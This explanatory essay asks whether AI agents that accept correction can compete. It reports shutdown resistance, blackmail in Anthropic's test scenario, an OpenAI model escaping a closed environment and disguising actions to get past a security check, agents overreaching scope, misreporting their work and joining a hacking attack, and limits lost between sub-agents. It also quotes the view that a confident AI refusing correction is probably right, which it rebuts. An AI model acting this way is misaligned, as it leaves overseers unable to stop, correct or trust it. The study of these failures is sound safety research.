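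One argument that agents that defer to people can compete is that people can copy their rivals' strategies. If an AI pursuing its own goals controls 1% of the world's resources and grows by building factories, buying land or investing in research, people can do the same with each 1% they control and grow as fast. Paul Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that her opponent has no winning strategy because she could use it first. Christiano assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use, a similarly sized group of people has an equivalent one that wins about as much "flexible" influence. This means resources and positions that they can later use for whatever they then want, so they don't have to settle their aims before they start competing.

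A one-time loss from making AI correctable would hardly matter in this contest, but a recurring one could decide it. Suppose people start with 99% of resources and both sides grow by 10% a year, so people keep their 99% share forever. If making their AI correctable takes a tenth of their resources once, their share falls only to 98.9%. If it instead lowers their growth to 9% every year, the other side catches up after about 500 years. In an economy that doubles every year, the same proportional reduction, from 100% growth to 90%, would let the other side catch up in about 90 years.

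Check-ins recur for as long as an agent works, so a side whose agents always checked in would fall steadily behind. Hudson's method may need extra training, but this seems to be needed only once for each new model.

Christiano called this an assumption because he thought it could fail in many ways. The most obvious is that people may not know how to build AI that is both highly capable and on their side. Unlike an AI's factories, people need food, air and safety, so they can't copy a strategy that makes the planet unlivable. People also spend much of what they have on the present. Christiano suggested counting only the resources that people devote to the long run, which gives the AI a one-time advantage at the start. If people hold 99% of all resources and devote half of them to the long run, they begin with 98% of the total that counts.

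Wei Dai, a computer scientist who discussed the essay with Christiano online, thought this answer was too easy. People might neglect the long run by mistake and regret it once they had thought more carefully. Even one early loss could then deprive them of much of what they would have wanted.

### Respecting a principal's mistakes

Dai's main objection was that correctability conflicts with long-run success. People make mistakes about money, strategy and whom to trust. An AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than one that works out what the user really needs and pursues it with superhuman skill. It will do worse still if rival AIs are looking for human errors to exploit. Some strategies may also be too subtle for people to understand, and an AI that may use only strategies its user understands can't copy them.

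The owner of the kitchenware shop might insist on opening a second branch in a street with no customers. A correctable agent would warn her and then sign the lease, while her competitor's agent takes the good site round the corner. Milli and colleagues found something similar for a single household robot, which could serve its owner better by sometimes disobeying, as long as its model of the owner was right.

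Christiano replied that Dai had the wrong kind of instruction in mind. Instead of ordering the AI to start a car company, the user would tell it to make her money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, or more broadly to gain influence that she can use later. The AI would serve the preferences about the near future, such as staying informed and in control, that she would have after thinking carefully with better information. It would know as much as any rival about which resources were worth having, because its training would draw on the judgement of an even more capable AI. It could therefore follow strategies she couldn't have invented herself.

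Dai replied that Christiano had earlier described much narrower agents, which take the actions their user would approve of or pursue the small goals she is already working toward. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the AI was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said the narrow agents were a stage in training, not the AI people would finally use. He acknowledged that one of his earlier posts had used the terms differently.

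"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) describes a corrigible agent as one that shuts down when the people in charge press the button. An AI that serves what its user would want on reflection might conclude that she would want it to keep running. It would then work against her attempt to switch it off, and it might be wrong about what she would want. Such an AI may be able to compete, but it would not be corrigible in this sense.

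Christiano saw less difference between the two ideas. He argued that people would, on reflection, want an AI they can correct, so an AI that understood them would normally let them correct it. He added that if a well-calibrated AI that understood people well decided not to be corrected, we should expect it to be right on average.

That reply is weakest when the AI's understanding is poor or its confidence is misplaced, which are the cases people want an off switch for. An AI with either fault would still conclude that it should keep running. The same problem arises in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where a robot that is certain of its judgement has no incentive to defer, even when it is wrong.

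When the discussion ended, several participants were still unsure what Christiano meant by "short-term", and the group had not agreed on whether one AI could be both competitive and correctable. Neither side closely examined a design in which an agent uses its best judgement of what its principal wants while it works, however subtle the strategy, but still obeys a real instruction to stop or change course. Such an agent would be corrigible in the 2015 sense, and it would lose ground to an uncorrectable rival only when its principal corrected it by mistake.

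Suppose the shop's owner corrects such an agent ten times a year. A justified correction saves the shop £400 and a mistaken one costs it £500. If 30% of her corrections are mistaken, the ten together earn the shop £1,300 a year. If the agent improves until 60% are mistaken, they cost the shop £1,400 a year. Dai's objection therefore becomes stronger as agents become better judges than their principals. The owner can reduce the loss by correcting less often and only on matters she knows better, such as her plan to retire, but she has to recognise that the agent has become the better judge.

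Chess programs have long been so strong that a player who overrules one will usually make its position worse, but people can still improve the decisions of business agents. Staff were right to stop Claudius from signing an illegal onion contract, and someone would have been right to tell Luna to order fewer scented candles. For now, accepting correction seems to make such agents stronger. That could change for one kind of decision at a time, probably for pricing before strategy, because an agent can learn from thousands of sales but from very few decisions to open a branch.

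### Tools, agents and bounded services

Other writers have asked whether people could stay in control by building AIs that only answer questions instead of agents, as a map program suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools will lose to agents for two reasons. First, a person who has to read and carry out every suggestion slows the system down and costs money, so firms will let the AI act directly. Second, an AI that learns to act also becomes more intelligent. It can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and which line of calculation to continue, so it will give better answers than a system that only processes whatever it receives.

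Events have mostly supported Gwern. Software firms that started with programs for suggesting the next line of code now sell agents that write and test whole changes. Developers have also used trial and error to train language models to reason at length, choosing which ideas to pursue and when to use a tool. This has improved the models' answers even to questions that require no action in the world. But the training builds on general knowledge that the models still get mostly from predicting text, which is closer to how the tools Gwern described learn.

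Neither of his reasons counts against accepting correction. The delay comes from a person approving each step, and a model can choose its own calculations just as well when its user can interrupt it. But training could create a conflict. If an agent scores points only for finished tasks, training will favour whatever makes interruption less likely. To prevent this, a developer could leave interrupted attempts out of the scores or use a reward like Hudson's. If a firm trained its model so heavily to accept correction that the model did worse on ordinary tasks, the firm would probably undo some of that training before release.

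In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative to both tools and long-lived agents, in which very advanced AI would consist of many services. Each service does a bounded task with a fixed budget and a fixed end. One might design a part, another test it and a third look for faults in the test. Services can act, so they avoid the main weakness of Gwern's tools. Improving AI also consists of such tasks, so Drexler argued that progress could be very fast without any system that pursues its own goals over the long run.

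Services in this arrangement are easy to correct because one that will soon finish its task has little to gain from preventing its replacement. Similarly, Hudson's agent has no reason to protect its goal when it cares only about its next reward. People wouldn't have to approve each step, because they could set the overall direction and replace a faulty service between tasks. Customers would lose little, since translating a text or designing a bridge doesn't require a service with long-term plans.

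Most AI work today fits part of this description. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and people still make most decisions about what a session should achieve. But Drexler expected more specialised systems than developers have built. One general model now translates, programs and makes purchases, and it may bring the same habits or faults to every task. Tasks are also getting longer, and Andon Labs gives its agents whole businesses to run without an end date.

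The weakness of bounded services is that someone has to connect them. Suppose the shop uses one service to choose pans, another to set prices and a third to answer complaints. Each may do its job well while nobody notices that all the complaints are about pans from the cheapest supplier. If the owner connects the services herself, her attention limits how far the system can grow. If she gives that job to an AI, she has put an agent with a broad mandate in charge of the rest. She can still replace any of the services overnight, but her control of the business now depends on whether that agent accepts correction.

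## Does an agent with a broad mandate stay correctable?

An owner who puts one agent in charge of her whole shop relies on it to stop when she tells it to, and there is a good argument that it will. Her mandate is itself an instruction, so an agent that works to raise profit because she asked has the same reason to obey when she tells it to stop, or to clear old stock instead. Her later order replaces the earlier one, just as a captain who chose where to cross a river still withdraws when her commander radios the order. On this view, a broad mandate lets the agent decide more on its own but doesn't weaken the owner's power to redirect or stop it.

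The argument can fail in four ways:

- The goal may give the agent a reason to avoid interruption.
- The agent may read its authority more widely than its principal meant.
- Agents that it directs may not inherit its limits.
- The principal may keep the right to stop it but no longer know enough to use that right.

An agent that buys from a forbidden supplier has exceeded its mandate, but it is still correctable if it stops when told. If it hides the purchase so that nobody will stop it, it is resisting correction. Reports of misbehaving agents often don't distinguish overreach from resistance, although an owner can fix overreach with a single message and may not be able to fix resistance at all.

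### Avoiding interruption

As Soares and colleagues argued, almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running. Max Harms argued in Wiblin's interview that training strengthens this tendency by rewarding models for persisting. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the conclusion needs more support because an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a reason to keep running for one goal need not outweigh the others.

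In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as office agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model handled email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Five leading models threatened to expose the affair in 79 to 96% of runs. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers thought the similar behaviour of rival companies' models pointed to a general risk.

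Blackmailing someone to cancel a shutdown is resistance to correction, but Anthropic had deliberately closed off every other way for the models to achieve their goals. It found that they preferred ethical means when they had any. When the models faced no threat and no conflict with their goals, they behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Anthropic knew of no such resistance in real use at the time.

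Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a simpler task. They gave 13 models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95% of the time.

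Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown came before the task, and 2% when told that it came before every other instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interrupting AI agents, notes that models resisted more when the shutdown command was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

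Thorstad objects that Palisade studied a single harmless task and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. He also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, in which three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained that the way to shut down was to keep calling for the next problem. The models also stopped resisting when told that the shutdown would erase them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more in that case. The likelier explanation is that the models were trying to finish the maths and had conflicting instructions, although ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain Grok 4's 67%.

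Newer models have not repeated the blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tested a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning, reran Anthropic's blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. Every model refused to spy. Some answers in the blackmail scenario were cut off by the length limit, but the models were refusing up to that point. Models may have become safer in general, or only in these two scenarios, which are well known in the field. The paper calls for harder, less public tests.

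In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) built a test that is harder to memorise. They took records of agents at work, cut each one off at a random point, inserted an order to stop, and recorded what the model did next. The records came from two sets of programming tasks and from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of these three sources, using six versions of the order and ten cut-off points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator.

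Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% on the real sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of tests on all three. The table shows the set with the most failures, along with two experiments without the signature check. In the first, the order to stop was genuine but the model could not confirm it. In the second, the researchers hid a false order in a file or search result that the agent read during its work, so the agent should have kept working.

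| Model | Ignored a genuine order, signature check available | Ignored a genuine order, no signature check | Obeyed a false order hidden in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
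| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, models that were wary of false orders also tended to ignore genuine ones. If a shop's agent halts whenever it reads "emergency stop", any supplier can halt it by putting those words in a price list. So part of the apparent resistance is reasonable doubt about who sent the order, and a signature removes most of that doubt.

Models sometimes disobey an order even after confirming that it is genuine. In the real developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed this. The models' most common explanation in these cases was that the task came first. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and ordered to stop at once, it took this as a reason to hurry up and apply its fix. These agents look more like an employee who is told to go home but insists on finishing a task first than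 like the models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's experiments.

Failure rates this low can still matter to someone who gives many orders. If an owner told her agent to stop once a week, and each order had an independent 1.4% chance of being ignored, she would have about an even chance of at least one ignored order in a year. At 0.3%, the chance would be about one in seven.

Biyani and colleagues point out a large gap in the test. It shows only what an agent does once an order arrives, so an agent that persuaded its principal never to give one would get a perfect score. The goals also came from the instructions, and a model that had kept a goal of its own from training might behave differently. All the tasks were in software. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models judged the programming tasks very likely to be tests (0.95 and 0.98 on a scale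 from 0 to 1) but were less sure about the real sessions (0.79).

People can stop an agent without relying on the model to comply. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) told agents to stop during a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old models by then, never stopped in 40 attempts. They didn't mention the order when it appeared in a command's output. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. A simple program outside the model, which ended the session when it detected the order, worked in all 120 attempts across six models.

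*The Law of Stop* explains that a model's refusal is only text, which has no effect until the surrounding program carries it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly asks developers to put shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, where it can't tamper with them. The shop owner can do this by blocking the agent's card and closing its accounts. This works only while she controls everything the agent uses, which gets harder as it opens supplier accounts and launches other agents.

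### Reading the mandate too widely

Most of the real incidents of 2026 involve agents that did more than anyone had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI asked it to work on a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions asked entrants to publish on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a way out of the closed environment that was supposed to prevent this. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up.

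In another case, the model tried to view other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it disguised its actions to get past the check and said so in its comments to the user. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because each step could look acceptable on its own. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and trained the model to retain them better. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the following weeks.

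OpenAI's account mentions no attempt by the model to resist the pause, but this is weak evidence of correctability because cutting off access doesn't need the model's cooperation. The barrier also complicates the idea that the model had only exceeded its mandate. A blocked connection is a standing instruction from the principal not to connect, and a model that spends an hour getting around it has disobeyed that instruction. Such a model might still stop when a person tells it to, but its owner can't rely on limits that it tries to get around.

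The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into the company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July. The agents went far beyond their task, but an order given a week after the attack is little evidence of whether they would have obeyed one during it.

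Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how often models overreach in this way by giving them a simulated hacking task with a defined set of permitted targets. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside that set in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, and no real systems were attacked. The measure counts only completed attacks, so some of the increase may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness, but the effect on a principal is the same because attempts that used to fail now succeed.

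In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model overstepped its scope. The company had planned to release it in October for long tasks with little human help. In tests, the model went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also did not always tell users accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Inaccurate reporting is the most worrying of these faults for correctability. A principal can stop an agent that oversteps if she hears about it, but if the agent misreports its work, she may not know there is anything to correct. The definition in *Corrigibility* also rules out deceiving the people who make corrections.

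Reports differ on whether OpenAI might still release the model. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* says OpenAI cancelled the release and will focus on making later models safer. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* treats the release as still possible once OpenAI has improved safety. Neither gives a new release date.

Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at staying in scope. The same persistence helped OpenAI's long-running model solve hard problems and get out of a closed environment.

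*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) measured a similar trade-off. It gave 13 agents 97 analysis tasks with several stages. At some stages, the right decision was to stop because an earlier requirement had failed. GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in 23% of those cases and continued correctly in 82% of the others. The researchers then told it that a justified stop counted as finishing the job and that wrongly continuing earned nothing. Correct stops rose to 79%, but correct continuations fell to 67%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction improves results only when more than about 21% of decisions call for a stop. A shop where one order in twenty is bad would do better without it, unless the bad orders cost much more than the missed good ones. Twelve of the 13 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time after the instruction, so it doesn't fix the problem on its own for most of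 them.

### Limits that agents don't pass on

A broad mandate often lets an agent hand work to other agents, and it may not pass on the owner's limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains how they get lost. The directing agent summarises the user's request and gives each sub-agent only part of it. The sub-agent then uses a password or key that identifies the software but not the user, and nothing at that point records what the user allowed. *MasDrift* (2026) tests whether limits survive this process. It includes no attacker, so any breach comes from how the agents divide and reword the job. For example, an agent asked to prepare a payment may treat the finished preparation as permission to pay.

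*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on rules for financial work in which a single agent kept all the policy facts it needed, while a directing agent with sub-agents, running on a mid-sized model, lost 85% of them.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a limit can stop working even when it is still mentioned. One model reviewed a request and correctly identified a required step, such as a security review before sending a document outside the company. A second model wrote a handover note, and a third read the note and chose an action. When the note stated the limit in full, the third model never took a forbidden action. When the note left the open question for someone else to settle, the limit stopped working in 76.7% of notes and the third model took a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. In one example, the note mentioned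 the missing approval but called it a formality, and the third model asked to send the document.

Simply putting the full limit back into the damaged notes cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. A reminder to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6% but left the notes just as faulty, so a chain of agents can end well even though its notes might cause the next agent to miss a limit. The tasks were artificial, and the instructions told the last model to treat the note as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding, which probably raised the failure rates. But a sub-agent in a real firm often has only the note to go on.

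Chen and colleagues tried a stricter solution. The directing agent quoted each of the user's requirements word for word and turned it into a rule that a program could test. Ordinary code then signed the list of rules and checked the final decision against it. Under attack, the share of runs whose final decision broke a requirement fell from 69.4% to 9.0% with the small model Qwen3-8B. But signing the list doesn't help if the list is already wrong. When the researchers slipped one hostile line into the request before signing, the violation rate rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another small model. An extra check on the list blocked all of these attacks, but with Qwen it also refused 45.8% of harmless requests.

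Stop orders can get lost in the same way as spending limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an interruption pass automatically from an agent to everything it has launched, that each agent receive narrower permissions than the one above it, and that agents check that they still have authority before every privileged action, especially after a delay. Even if a directing agent is fully correctable, the twenty buyers under it could keep buying after their principal says stop, simply because the order never reached them.

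### The right to stop without the knowledge to use it

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated the right to decide, which they called formal authority, from effective control over decisions, which they called real authority. Real authority depends on who has the information. Suppose the principal learns which option is best with probability E, and her subordinate learns it with probability e. If she knows, she decides. If only the subordinate knows, she does better to accept the proposal than to choose blindly. The subordinate therefore makes a share of the decisions equal to

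(1 − E) × e

although the principal can overrule any of them.

If the shop's owner studies 60% of orders closely enough to judge them and her agent can judge 90%, the agent in effect decides 36% of all orders, which is 90% of those she doesn't study. If business grows tenfold and she still studies the same number, her share drops to 6% and the agent decides about 85%. The agent's mandate hasn't changed, and the off switch works as well as before. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that determine a subordinate's real authority, and fast agents produce both.

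Delegating means deliberately giving up some control. In Aghion and Tirole's "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), this can be worthwhile because a subordinate with more real authority also shows more initiative. Being overruled probably doesn't discourage a software agent as it might an employee, so the agent's owner may gain less by giving up control.

An agent can also gain real authority through the choices it presents. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and describes the trade-offs can end up in control even when managers approve every decision. If an agent shows the owner three suppliers, she chooses among them, but the agent has already rejected forty others. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a related concern about AI systems far more capable than people. Legislatures can safely delegate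 power to central banks and courts because legislators can monitor these institutions, judge their work and take the power back. If an AI understood its principals much better than they understood it, they might formally keep the right to take power back but not know when to use it.

No experiment has followed a principal long enough to observe this, but the incidents at OpenAI show that people can be slow to learn what their agents have done. The company took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. On 20 September, a different research model escaped an offline training environment and contacted a public chatbot. Specialists were watching for trouble, but they still took hours to stop the model. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

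Correcting an agent late may also fail to undo the damage. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry that its long-running model had published, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The harm was slight in that case. The Singapore Consensus calls for being able to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop them, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for doing so.

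Better monitoring restores some of the principal's knowledge. OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session that seems to be evading a limit and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. But a tired user who approves requests by reflex may dismiss those alerts too. *The Law of Stop* describes exercises in which human overseers' growing inattention and trust helped models get past them as much as the models' skill did.

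### What developers tell their models

Both of the largest developers publish rules on keeping their models correctable. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine people's ability to pause, correct or retrain it. Claude may object to an order but shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to get its way. It should stay within what its principals have authorised and avoid serious actions they would forbid if asked.

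The constitution treats waiting as a drawback during long unattended tasks. Claude should look for a way to ask someone its question, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse, and keep working in the meantime. It should take special care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If another agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that approval was given and check it before doing anything consequential.

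OpenAI's Model Spec has covered long tasks since September 2025. An agent should agree on its scope with the user in advance, including which smaller goals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. Every scope must include a time when the agent stops all activity unless someone renews its authority. The Model Spec also forbids models from adopting goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

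OpenAI and Anthropic agree that an agent should obey a stop order, but differ on what happens when nobody gives one. OpenAI's time limit works even if the principal has forgotten that the agent exists, which makes it useful against stray sub-agents and inattentive owners, but each renewal requires a check-in. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement about when to pause, which saves time but fails when the model misses a point where it should pause. Models also don't always follow written rules. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's own standard on scope, and Claude Code's automated check exists because Claude sometimes goes beyond what its users want.

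### What the shop's owner would see

Suppose the owner has told her agent to raise profit and lets it hire other agents. Each failure would leave different traces.

| Failure | What might happen in the shop | Signs the owner could notice | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent avoids interruption | She tells it to stop buying, and it places one more order to complete a bulk discount | Orders timed after her message, replies such as "nearly finished", bad news that arrives late | An agent that keeps her content so that she never wants to stop it |
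| It reads its authority too widely | It signs a year's contract because that lowers the price per pan | New suppliers, new accounts, unfamiliar kinds of payment | Many small steps that each look normal |
| Its sub-agents don't inherit the limits | It tells a buying agent to fill the shelves by December and leaves out the £1,000 limit | Large orders from an unfamiliar account, charges that continue after a shutdown | Notes between agents, unless she keeps copies |
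| She no longer knows enough to stop it | It offers her three suppliers a month, all of which suit its plan | She can't explain why the shop uses its main supplier, and hasn't rejected a proposal since spring | Almost everything, as long as sales are good |

Overreach is the easiest problem to catch from records. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts it into four kinds. The agent may use data it doesn't need, such as customers' addresses when it is choosing a supplier. It may use tools outside its permission, such as the owner's personal email. Its actions may affect outsiders who never agreed to them. Its actions may also continue after the job is over, as when a Christmas order renews in January. The owner can look for all four in a monthly bank statement and a list of the accounts the agent has opened. She should get both from the bank and the suppliers rather than from the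 agent, since an agent that misreports its work would misreport these records too.

She could test for both resistance and lost limits by sending surprise stop orders, like the random recalls that could test drones, and checking whether any agent spends money in the next hour. Even after fifty successful drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and an agent that recognised the drills might behave differently when more was at stake. So she also needs a way to cut off the agents' money without their help, such as a single card that they all have to use and she can block from her phone.

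She can check her own knowledge by judging a few orders each month before she reads the agent's recommendation, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for reviewers. If she can no longer form an opinion, she has lost real authority over that part of the business, even if the agent would obey her.

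## Will competition remove check-ins that most would rather keep?

Sending surprise stop orders, checking bank records and reviewing a monthly sample of purchases take the shop owner's time, and a rival shop may skip them. Two owners might both prefer that everyone checked their agents, but both stop because neither wants to be the only one spending time on checks. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whether firms using AI agents face one depends on how much a firm loses when its unchecked agents do harm.

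### Two shops

Suppose two kitchenware shops each decide whether their agents must check in. In the table, the first number is the profit of the owner's shop and the second is her rival's.

| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Owner drops check-ins** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps check-ins, the owner earns 4 by dropping hers and 3 by keeping them. If the rival drops them, she earns 2 by dropping hers and 1 by keeping them. She does better without check-ins either way, and so does her rival. Both therefore drop them and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept them.

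Suppose each shop is charged an amount L if it drops check-ins, to represent the harm its agent does without review. If its rival keeps check-ins, a shop earns 4 − L by dropping them and 3 by keeping them. If its rival drops them, it earns 2 − L by dropping them and 1 by keeping them. Keeping check-ins is therefore the better choice in both cases if L is above 1. If L is below 1, both shops still drop them but earn less. For example, each earns 1.1 if L is 0.9.

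L covers only the harm that the shop pays for. If an unreviewed agent does harm worth 3 and customers and suppliers bear three-quarters of it, L is 0.75. Both shops then drop check-ins and earn 1.25 each, while customers and suppliers lose 4.5 between them. The combined total is −2, compared with 6 if both shops had kept checking.

The game also assumes that the shops are in the same position. A shop that is far behind might gain 3 from the extra speed instead of 1, so an L of 2 would restrain the leader but not the shop behind it. A shop close to bankruptcy has even less to lose, because it can't pay out more than it owns.

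The game also leaves out agents that are good enough to need no check. If reviewers caught almost nothing, both shops might earn 5 without check-ins, and competition would only remove checks that wasted time. Orders with a 1% chance of losing £30 are already close to that point. Competition does harm when both shops would still earn more if both checked, as with contracts that could lose £3,000.

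Real shops also compete month after month. Suppose each keeps check-ins for as long as the other does, and drops them for good once the other stops. A shop that stops first gains 1 that month and loses 1 in every later month, so stopping is unprofitable if the shop values next month's profit more than half as much as this month's. But this works only if each owner can see whether the other still checks in, and customers and competitors usually can't.

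### Selection among many agents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied similar reasoning to a whole population of agents in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet all three conditions, because developers build many versions, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. If agents that ask less, hide awkward facts or protect their own position bring in more money, firms will copy them more often, even if nobody wants an agent that avoids oversight. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour such agents.

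One reply is that people choose which agents succeed. Farmers bred dogs to obey, and buyers who drop an agent after its first lie select for honesty. Hendrycks partly agrees, since he recommends careful design of agents' motivations, limits on their actions and institutions that reward cooperation. But buyers can only select for traits they notice, and a lie is much harder to spot than an interruption. Still, the worst offenders didn't win Andon Labs' vending contests, where agents could cheat almost freely, so cheating doesn't reliably make an agent more competitive.

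Another reply is that there is little variation to select from, because most agents run on models from a few companies. When OpenAI shelves a model, every agent that would have used it disappears. That concentration could slow the process Hendrycks describes, but it would also let a bad trait in one popular model spread quickly.

How fast check-ins could disappear depends on whether shops without them outgrow the others or the others copy them. Suppose shops whose agents never check in make 1% of sales and grow 10% faster each year than the rest. They would need about 48 years to reach half of all sales. Imitation could be far quicker, since an owner who sees a rival doing well can change her agent's settings in an afternoon.

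*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no agent disobeys or deceives anyone. Firms, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. When AI can fill those roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want, and people have less bargaining power. These changes can reinforce one another, because firms that need few staff could spend their profits lobbying against rules that would slow them down. Each check-in that a firm drops slightly reduces its need for people. Most people could lose their say over what the agents' principals do, even if every agent still obeys its principal.

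People would still own the firms and the AI, and would still vote, but that might not be enough to preserve their influence. A minority of people own most shares, and ownership is worth something only while governments protect it. Many states that live on oil revenue answer less to their citizens than states that depend on taxes, and something similar might happen with AI. Norway is an exception, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that people would do better to settle who controls AI systems before they depend on them. Obedient agents might also help the people they work for to notice that they are losing influence and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this loss could happen but don't measure how fast, so their paper is better evidence that the risk is possible than that it is near.

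Some people may give up control without any pressure from rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Others strongly dispute that view, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI.

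### Where L could come from

Several laws and practices could make unchecked agents expensive for the firms that run them, or bind all rivals at once.

| Source of pressure | In force in December 2026? | Does it reach militaries? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability law | Yes | Barely. US courts, for example, can shield contractors that followed a design the government approved |
| Insurance for harm by agents | Insurers can offer it, but have little basis for setting prices | Hardly, since governments usually bear their own losses |
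| Human-oversight duties in the EU AI Act | No. They start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | No. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes |
| California's SB 53, on the largest AI developers | Yes, since January 2026 | Only indirectly, through developers that also sell to armed forces |
| The 2026 Singapore Consensus | Published, but binds nobody | No |

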